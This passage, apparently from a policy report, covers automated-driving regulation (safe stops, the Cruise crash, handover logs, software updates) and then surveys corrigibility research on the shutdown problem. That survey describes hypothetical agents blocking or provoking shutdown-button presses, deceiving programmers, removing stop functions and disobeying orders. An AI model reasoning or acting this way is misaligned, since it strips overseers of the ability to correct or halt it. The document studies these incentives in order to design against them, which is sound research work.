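Karakaya points out that "minimal" does not mean "minimum". Nobody can know in advance what the lowest possible risk is, because it depends on what other people on the road do next. A minimal risk condition is better than the alternatives the car could detect and carry out, all of which may have been bad.

A car may comply with every paragraph of the regulation and still stop in the middle lane of a motorway at night with an unconscious person inside. A driver who approaches at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 8 m/s² needs about 135 metres to stop, so they have to notice the hazard lights and realise that the car is stationary from at least that far away. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds needs another 72 metres.

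The car could instead continue slowly to a better place to stop, like the white paper's car that continues at 80 km/h. For a minor fault, driving another two kilometres to a lay-by could well be safer than stopping immediately. But the car then relies for longer on a system that has just reported a problem, with nobody able to correct it. Regulation No. 157 seems to allow little of this, since the car has to slow down during the manoeuvre and end it at a standstill. Safe shutdown is at least as hard to define for an AI agent halfway through a task.

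### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco showed that leaving the traffic lane can be more dangerous than staying stopped in it. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but ran over her, and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

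Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi's system detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the system neither classified nor tracked them.

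Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision that risked serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The pullover was a reasonable response to the collision that the system had inferred. After a minor scrape, moving to the kerb clears the lane, and San Francisco's fire department had been complaining that stalled driverless cars blocked its engines. NHTSA's 2017 guidance on behaviour after a crash also suggested, depending on severity, "moving the vehicle to a safe position off the roadway". It listed removing motive power as another option, but gave no advice for a vehicle that has not identified what it hit.

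A preference for stopping outside the traffic therefore needs an exception. If a car has hit something and cannot identify or locate it, the car should stay put until somebody has checked, even in a live lane. Similar reasoning applies to BSI's shuttle with the damaged lidar, since a vehicle that cannot sense its surroundings properly is safer not moving. Cars will sometimes block a road after a trivial bump as a result. That seems acceptable, although it would be a serious drawback if the stopped car held up an ambulance.

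After a collision, an ALKS has an easier task than Cruise's taxi, which had nobody inside to get out and look. The ALKS has to respond as national traffic law requires, for instance by stopping, and give a takeover request. Once stationary, it may stay there while it waits for the driver, who can usually get out and check.

### Rules for vehicles with no driver

Some carmakers that have paused their Level 3 systems may go straight to Level 4, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues report.

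The UN text on automated driving systems adopted in June 2026 covers vehicles with no driver and changes the terminology. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of late amendments to the draft, refers to a "mitigated risk condition" and specifies a deceleration of 4 m/s² in the same table. "Mitigated" is more accurate because it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been.

The new rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly hazard lights. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space. The last two go well beyond what the ALKS rules describe, and would allow a vehicle that still works properly to avoid stopping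 in traffic.

The reporting rules are weaker. A manufacturer has to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE's *ADS*, a proposal from April 2026, notes that the regulatory text does not require a report if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. The manufacturer also does not have to report conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre under this heading. A crash like Cruise's would presumably be reportable as a crash, but it might not count as a failed manoeuvre because the taxi did eventually stop.

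With no driver on board, a person at a remote centre may be the only one who can check on a stopped vehicle. The draft UN text referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only one, remote termination, according to an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal called for the next version to define the different kinds of remote support. Without these definitions, it is hard to say who should decide whether a vehicle may move again after a collision.

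The European Union has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. According to a 2026 EU regulation, they allow these vehicles for specific uses, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the technical requirements, and its current version dates from March 2026.

The United States still has only voluntary guidance on this point. In October 2026, NHTSA gave the UN group a list of possible chapters for its new guidance, including driverless deployment, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). The chapter on crashes could specify when a vehicle should stay where it is.

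## Recording who was in control and changing the software

A driver who overrides a car corrects it once, but the software that caused the mistake stays in the car, and usually in thousands of others of the same model. Only the manufacturer can change the software, sometimes under pressure from a regulator, and both need a reliable record of what happened.

### The log of handovers

Rule 16 of the Ethics Commission calls for the division of responsibility between driver and vehicle to be "documented and stored", especially at handovers. The Commission also wanted an international standard for logging handovers, since cars and their technology cross borders. It did not list what to record.

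Section 63a of Germany's amended Road Traffic Act requires a car with an automated driving function to store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, and whenever the system requests a takeover or develops a technical fault. The act limits storage to six months, or three years if the car has been in a crash.

In 2016 NHTSA asked companies to record whether the system or the driver was in control in any crash that injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. It also wanted data on near misses that the system had handled well, to develop new measures of safety. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA left out the near misses but extended the period, asking who was in control "leading up to, during, and immediately following a crash". NHTSA acknowledged that there was no standard set of data for working out why an automated car had crashed.

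At the UN, the carmakers' association OICA presented a "data storage system for automated driving" in March 2018, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Intelligent Transport Systems-Automated Driving* (2018). The details came late. In February 2020, four months before the vote on Regulation No. 157, the draft still had empty sections waiting for the data storage group's text, as GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD provisions for the draft ALKS UN Regulation* (2020) records. The finished regulation requires every ALKS to log, with the date and time:

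- each time the system switches on or off, and whether the driver used the switch, the wheel, the brake or the accelerator
- each takeover request and its cause
- minimal-risk manoeuvres and emergency manoeuvres
- severe failures and detected collisions
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input.

Because of the last item, a driver who claims the car resisted their input can at least check whether it did. The log must also identify the software running at the time, so investigators can tell whether a later update has already fixed the fault.

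### What the log can settle

The log should settle most disputes in which a driver blames the system for a crash that happened during manual driving, or a manufacturer blames the driver for a crash that the system caused. It also shows whether the car requested a takeover and how long the driver took to respond, which is relevant to the German duty to take over without delay.

A handover log reveals much less about why a crash happened than about who was in control. An ordinary crash recorder, as defined in European Union rules, adds technical data such as the car's change in speed and whether the anti-lock brakes were active. Neither device has to record what the automated driving system detected or where the driver was looking. In Tempe, investigators needed the test car's much richer data to discover that Uber's system had kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. A handover log would have shown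 little more than that the system was active and that a collision occurred.

An accurate log can also be misleading. Suppose the woman in the queue looks up, sees a stationary lorry and wrenches the wheel half a second before the impact. The system switches off, so she is in control when the car hits the lorry. The log preserves the order of events, but its times need only be accurate to within a second, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time. An investigator could see that she took over very late, but probably not whether she could still have avoided the lorry.

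A log also cannot show whether a takeover request came in time, because the texts set no standard for that. Nor can it show whether a German driver should have taken over without a request. NHTSA warned the states in 2017 that identifying who was operating the vehicle "may not necessarily determine liability". GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the data was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control, though others could use it to settle liability, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

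People outside the company also have to be able to read the log. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them. Work on a fuller record is under way. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government on what the next UN system should store for safety monitoring and investigating incidents. A May 2026 proposal for the new UN rules on automated driving systems specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. These would help show what the car could have detected, but would not cover the start of a takeover request given 10 seconds before a crash.

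### Recalls and safety assessments

NHTSA can order a recall even if no federal standard covers the technology. In September 2016 it issued a bulletin on how this power applies to automation. According to the White House's *Encouraging the Safe and Responsible Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, a system that relies on the driver to watch the road may be defective if it does not adequately account for distracted drivers who fail to retake control. A manufacturer therefore may not be able to defend a poor handover by pointing out that the driver ignored the manual.

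NHTSA later used the power in much this way. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot, a Level 2 system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update, sent wirelessly, that added warnings and checks. Cruise's recall the month before had also consisted of new software. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's update had been adequate. Updating software is quicker than replacing a part in two million cars, but it is harder to tell whether the change has worked, because that depends on how drivers respond.

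Recalls deal with defects already on the road, but the 2016 policy also gave NHTSA a way to learn about changes earlier. NHTSA asked each company for a "Safety Assessment", a letter stating whether a system met the guidance in 15 areas, and for a new letter after any significant update. An update was significant if it would lead to a new safety evaluation in any of those areas. Examples included a higher speed range, new types of road and a different way of reaching a minimal risk condition. The company would describe the update and its expected effect on performance.

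This was a request, although NHTSA was considering making it mandatory. It could not take effect until the agency had completed a review required by the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information federal agencies may demand. A year later NHTSA replaced the letter with a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment", which companies could publish if they wished. NHTSA dropped the expectation of a new assessment after each significant update, and wrote instead that companies "will presumably wish to update these documents over time". It also suggested that states consider requiring notice of significant upgrades to cars already sold.

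Under the 2017 guidance, a company could change how its cars give a takeover request without telling NHTSA, unless the change corrected a safety defect. The agency kept its power to act against dangerous software but gave up a regular way to learn of software changes. The 2016 letter would have been a modest safeguard, since companies assessed themselves, but NHTSA would at least have known which changes to examine.

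### Updates under type approval

Software updates raise a different problem where authorities approve a model before sale, because the car that passed the tests may be running different software a year later. UN Regulation No. 156 addresses this. Zastrow (2021), in a talk for the carmaker Stellantis, described the regulation's objective as ensuring that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant with vehicle type approval". He also said that manufacturers intended to use updates to add new functions to cars already on the road.

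GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a report on a test phase from December 2019, so the drafters had tried out the procedure before the vote. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) entered into force on 22 January 2021, the same day as the ALKS regulation. The manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates, and can give the software behind each approved system an identification number. Before releasing an update, it must assess whether the change affects an existing approval and, if so, get an extension from the approval authority. A change to how an ALKS judges whether the driver is available would very probably need an extension.

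The regulation also covers updates installed by cable in a workshop, as the software company itemis explains. For over-the-air updates, the car must be in a safe state during installation, a failed update must not leave it unusable, and the manufacturer must inform the user.

This is much stricter than the American guidance, but the manufacturer still makes the first decision about whether a change affects the approval. If its engineers wrongly conclude that it does not, the authority may not examine the update before release. The approval of the management process reduces this risk but does not remove it. Some details were also still unclear five years after the regulation took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a question about when updates to registered vehicles require identification numbers.

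If a manufacturer wants to use a software update to add an ALKS to cars already registered in Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency asks how the manufacturer will get the owner's or keeper's consent. The manufacturer must also explain how it will tell them to amend the registration record and inform their insurer.

Requiring the owner's consent is harder to defend when an update repairs something dangerous. Under the Commission's Rule 11, manufacturers must keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and improve them where this is technically possible and reasonable. The Commission also suggested that a car check whether all critical updates are installed and make the automated function unavailable if one is missing. An owner who refused an update could still drive the car by hand. This compromise is sensible and fits the Commission's view of personal autonomy better than a compulsory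 update would.

### Systems that go on learning

In all these cases, people write or train new software, and somebody checks it before it reaches the road. Software that changes itself while the car is driving would bypass that check.

In section 11.3 of its report, the Commission distinguished "learning systems", which developers train before release, from "self-learning systems", which also improve themselves in operation. Both kinds were already in use in 2017. The Commission's examples were, respectively, software for identifying objects and a system that adapts the car's handling to its driver.

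The Commission was concerned that individual cars' knowledge would diverge as they gathered experience. Two cars might leave the factory with identical software, and after a year one might brake for a plastic bag that the other drove through. A test of the model would then be a poor guide to how either car behaves. The Commission also asked who would be accountable for what such a system had learned.

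Rule 18 permits self-learning systems if they make driving safer, meet the safety requirements for functions relevant to vehicle control, and do not undermine the Commission's other rules. Section 11.3 applies this test to the technology of the time. The Commission wanted regulation to keep self-learning systems separate from safety-critical functions until there was sufficient certainty that they could assess situations correctly or comply with safety requirements. It could imagine using them only in functions "not directly safety-relevant", such as an interface that adapts to the way a person drives.

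That example could be unsafe at Level 3, where the interface delivers the takeover request. If the interface learned that a driver disliked loud warnings and made them quieter, it would be changing one of the most safety-critical signals in the car. For these systems, the Commission's line would have to fall within the interface, between the seat position and the takeover request.

A car that does not learn on the road cannot learn from being interrupted. If the woman in the queue brakes every morning because the car follows lorries too closely, it will follow them just as closely the next day, and the useful information in her braking is lost. But the car also cannot learn to prevent her from braking, whereas some learning agents could come to avoid interruption, a problem studied in research on corrigibility. The Commission was concerned with safety, approval and accountability, and did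 not give this risk as a reason.

### Learning across the fleet

The information in her braking can still be kept. The Commission proposed that manufacturers send the errors they found to a neutral body, which would keep a central catalogue of hazardous situations. One idea was a database of cases in which a car had misread its surroundings and the automated mode had switched off as a result. Developers could learn from those failures without letting any single car retrain itself.

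Companies now do something similar with their own fleets. Cars send back recordings of selected events, which can include a driver taking over. Engineers use these recordings to train a new version of the software on the company's computers. They test it in simulation and on the road, then send it to the fleet over the air. The software in each car normally doesn't change between updates.

An override can therefore affect later software, but only after people have chosen the data and tested the result. They can still choose badly, for example by treating fewer interventions as a sign of progress. A new version may have fewer interventions because it drives better, or because drivers have to pull harder on the wheel to override it. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer of an ALKS has to justify the force needed for an override to the testing organisation, so a change to it should receive some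 scrutiny.

The Commission's advice never led to an explicit UN ban on systems that learn while in use. In February 2021 the Russian delegate to GRVA argued that artificial intelligence was simply software and needed no design requirements of its own. The parts suppliers' association CLEPA replied that regulators still had to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to whole fleets, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021).

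By September 2022 GRVA had taken the view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment. OICA supported this, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records. On that view, a car that rewrote its own steering software while driving would be producing unapproved versions. In effect, cars may not change software relevant to type approval by themselves, though they can still learn in other functions, such as setting the cabin temperature a driver prefers.

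Some delegates wanted to go further. In May 2023 an expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning*, 2023). GRVA changed the title of the draft on artificial intelligence from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough. WP.29 eventually adopted only a set of "considerations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

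The UN rules adopted in June 2026 place more emphasis on safety after approval. They require manufacturers to manage safety throughout a system's life and to monitor the system once it is on the road, S&P Global reports. In the United States, where no authority approves a new version before release, NHTSA's guidance does not prohibit systems from learning while in use. Its October 2026 list of possible new chapters includes continuous safety monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

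## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

A system might learn to avoid interruption while it operates, but alignment researchers also worried about systems that plan ahead towards a goal. Such a system could work out, before anyone had ever interrupted it, that an interruption would make the goal harder to reach.

### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

The usual model is an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent chooses the action that makes this number highest on average. When researchers write that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it chooses this way.

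Suppose a robot scores a point for each cup of coffee it delivers and expects to deliver ten more today. If somebody switches it off, it delivers none of them. It therefore scores better by disabling the switch first, unless the effort would lose it more cups than the risk of a shutdown would. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has this incentive even if it has no survival instinct.

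The same reasoning applies to a change of goal. A robot that scores futures by the number of cups of coffee it makes gives a low score to a future in which it makes tea, even if it knows that its programmers meant to ask for tea.

*Utility indifference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains alignment research, points out that a robot able to rewrite its own code would have a reason to delete a function that programmers had added to halt it when someone presses a button. The rest of its code would still search for ways to deliver coffee, and the function would interfere with that.

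The scope of the argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on may serve some of them and harm others. This is a fair objection to the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown, but it is less reassuring to a programmer who may have specified an agent's goal incorrectly.

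### The definition and the five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a formal problem. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They presented the paper at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. By their definition, a corrigible agent:

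1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers
4. preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Corrigibility requires much more than obeying a stop command. An agent that always stopped when told to but didn't report a broken shutdown button would fail the third part.

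One obvious remedy that the paper rejects is to penalise the agent for deception, blocking the shutdown button and similar behaviour. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

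The other remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn from people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what that consists of. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The agent would accept correction about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximise.

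Corrigibility as a whole was too broad to analyse, so the paper concentrates on the shutdown problem, which concerns a single button. It asks for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
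4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the fifth requirement the problem would be trivial, because an agent that never did anything would pass.

### Blocking the button or provoking a press

In the model, the agent first takes an action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and acts again, either shutting down or carrying on.

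The agent's score comes from its normal utility function unless somebody presses the button, in which case it gets a fixed score for shutting down and a lower one for anything else. This easily meets the first requirement, because after a press the agent always scores higher by shutting down. The problem arises in the first step, when the agent can still influence what the programmers will do.

Suppose it has three possible first actions:

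- **Work honestly.** This is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press.
- **Block the button.** The effort reduces the value to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 0.1.
- **Provoke a press.** This is also worth 9, and raises the chance to 0.9.

If *c* is the payoff for shutting down, the average scores are:

- honest work: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
- blocking: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*
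- provoking: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*

Blocking beats honest work if *c* is below 7.75, and provoking beats it if *c* is above 10.25. Three payoffs show the pattern:

| Payoff for shutting down | Honest work | Blocking | Provoking | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Block the button |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Work honestly |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Provoke a press |

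Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the lower limit. For any blocking action of this kind, there is a payoff below which the agent prefers blocking to honest work. The proof calculates this limit by multiplying the cost of blocking by the chance of no press under honest work, dividing by the reduction in the chance of a press, and subtracting the result from the value of blocking. Here that is 9 − (1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding upper limit, the payoff above which the agent prefers provoking to honest work.

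An agent with an incentive to be switched off can be dangerous. If it cannot press its own shutdown button, it has to persuade the programmers to press it, and one way to do that is to deliberately cause harm.

### Utility indifference

In this simple case, Soares and colleagues would set the payoff at 10, the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. This lies between the two limits. But the range narrows as the utility lost through manipulation falls. If blocking and provoking each reduce the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the payoff has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025.

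A fixed payoff also goes out of date. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 from carrying on, a payoff of 10 for shutting down gives it a strong reason to block the button. Armstrong's technique of utility indifference deals with this by recalculating the payoff. For each first action, it adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = (average normal score if nobody presses) − (average shutdown score if somebody does)

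The agent now expects 10 after honest work and 9 after blocking or provoking a press, whether or not the button is pressed. The chance of a press no longer affects the comparison, so the agent works honestly and would not give up even 0.01 to change that chance. If somebody presses the button, the agent still shuts down, because the correction adds the same amount to every final action.

The drawback is that the agent will not give up 0.01 to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop on a shutdown command reduces the value of its work from 10 to 9.99. Suppose also that the shutdown function gives 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep running after a press. The agent's calculation would be:

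| Software | Score without a press | Shutdown score | Correction | Score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction offsets the whole penalty, so the agent leaves the stop command out. Theorem 6 proves that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty. For the same reason, the agent would not use any resources to repair its own button. This is hard to fix because the technique makes the agent act exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, so the button has no value to it. The fourth requirement therefore conflicts with this reading of the fifth.

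Indifference also lets the agent gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck, which the paper calls managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average normal score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well, which raises its average from 5 to 10.

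Later variants had similar problems. In one described on Arbital, the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. Such an agent might buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost, as though this gave it a 75% chance of winning. Another variant, by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, cuts the causal link between the button and the events that lead to a press. That should remove the agent's reason to try the trick, but according to Arbital, the agent would probably then misjudge what is happening around it.

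All of this assumes that somebody can define a safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues thought was itself difficult. If the agent on the building site stops every machine at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down the unfinished structure, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days after the command.

### Learning agents that ignore interruptions

Other researchers studied agents that learn by trial and error instead of starting with a full model of the world. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong asked how to stop such an agent from learning to avoid the people who interrupt it.

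In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going out for a box therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The shutdowns unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

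Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, imposed from outside, rather than as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They allow interruptions to become almost certain over time but not at first, because an agent that people always stopped at the same point could never explore beyond it.

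Whether a standard algorithm passes depends on how it learns. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it. If someone interrupts the robot outside, it still values being outside as if it could go on to fetch the box. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions lower the value it assigns to being outside and it learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change that makes Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

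According to Arbital, these agents are interruptible because Q-learning cannot represent the possibility that it will not take the best action next, so it cannot plan around an interruption. A more general agent that understood what the button was for would probably not have that limitation. The method also does not cover agents that can rewrite themselves, and it assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward. Within those limits, it works and solves a practical problem for people who train robots under supervision.

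### The off-switch game

The indifferent agent has no preference about whether someone presses the button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted an agent with a positive reason not to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they gave their robot the goal of doing what is best for a human without telling it exactly what that is.

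The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 to the human who can switch it off, and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows the plan's value, she allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Her decision gives the robot information about the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm.

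The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 4, still better than acting. At two-fifths it is worth 2, and the robot gains nothing by waiting. A more confident robot stops waiting at a lower error rate. If it is 90% sure that the plan is good, it stops once she is wrong more than a tenth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They accept that the robot should sometimes ignore the human, for instance if she is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

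Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants chooses worse plans, and the loss grows with the number of plans available. The game also has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the plan's value in another way, it might disable the switch, learn the value, and then decide for itself.

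### When the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from Berkeley, models a robot that receives many orders from a person, infers the person's preferences from them, and does what it thinks the person would want. If the robot's model is right, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order, and the two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

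That argument for disobedience depends on the robot's model of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that people cared about from the model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, a cleaning robot with no concept of noise would probably treat a midnight order to stop vacuuming as a mistake. Adding superfluous features made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. They advised erring on the side of obedience for the time being.

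*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly this kind of robot can fail. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the Berkeley group's general set-up, a robot serves a person whose preferences it has to learn. Carey's robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows the risky plan's true value. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot counts the −50 as +54.

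The faulty robot takes the risky plan whatever the human orders, because it calculates that this plan is better in both cases. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

A shutdown button does not help if the robot treats the command only as evidence about her preferences, since no evidence would change its choice. Carey then tried other remedies:

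- **Force the robot to obey the button.** She can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. The average result rises to 0.9, unless the robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work.
- **Pay the robot well for shutting down.** It shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the result is 0.
- **Make it indifferent.** This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little. It fails if avoidance brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

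Carey invented these numbers, so they do not show how often such errors would happen. But the theorem about the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs and goals are set up correctly, and people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that would be simple enough to verify and would override everything else. Carey also wanted the agent to have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it.

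### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. In Thornley's version, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The first theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause one. Most of the conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The most debatable is that the agent does not mind manipulating the button in itself.

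An agent with no preference about the button would have no reason to interfere with it, but the second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in the long run to 3 in the short. Thornley extends this reasoning to the other pairs and finds that the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

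The third theorem states that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up in some situations to prevent shutdown. For example, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will sometimes give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. Designers can't just remove patience, because it is much of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the information a shutdown request gives the agent. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an urgent request from a human is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people should take it seriously. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and Carey's objection applies here too, since the agent has to care about the right things and draw the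 right conclusion. But Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, unless one adds assumptions about how little it cares.

### Formal proposals of 2025 and 2026

Designers can also use Thornley's theorems to see what they might change. Thornley chose to drop completeness, the condition that an agent can always either rank two options or treat them as exactly equal. People often fail to meet this condition. Someone torn between two careers may stay torn even if one of them offers an extra £10 a year, although the extra money would settle the choice if the two had been exactly equal.

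In the resulting proposal, POST-agency, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would rather find five facts than four before a given stopping time, but has no preference between stopping sooner and later. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way on small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

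Thorstad objects that these agents would still choose the short game about half the time even if the longer one offered a thousand times as many coins. An assistant that had no preference between finishing a job and stopping halfway would be of limited use. That limitation may be acceptable in an agent that could do great damage, but this depends on how likely such an agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which is disputed.

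*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a different approach, closer to utility indifference. The agent can reject any correction without losing reward, and if it accepts one, it is rewarded as though it had rejected it. In the worked example, the agent would get 9 for blocking the shutdown button but 10 if it could simply refuse the shutdown, so it would have no reason to block the button. A slight extra reward for accepting then makes the agent prefer accepting to refusing.

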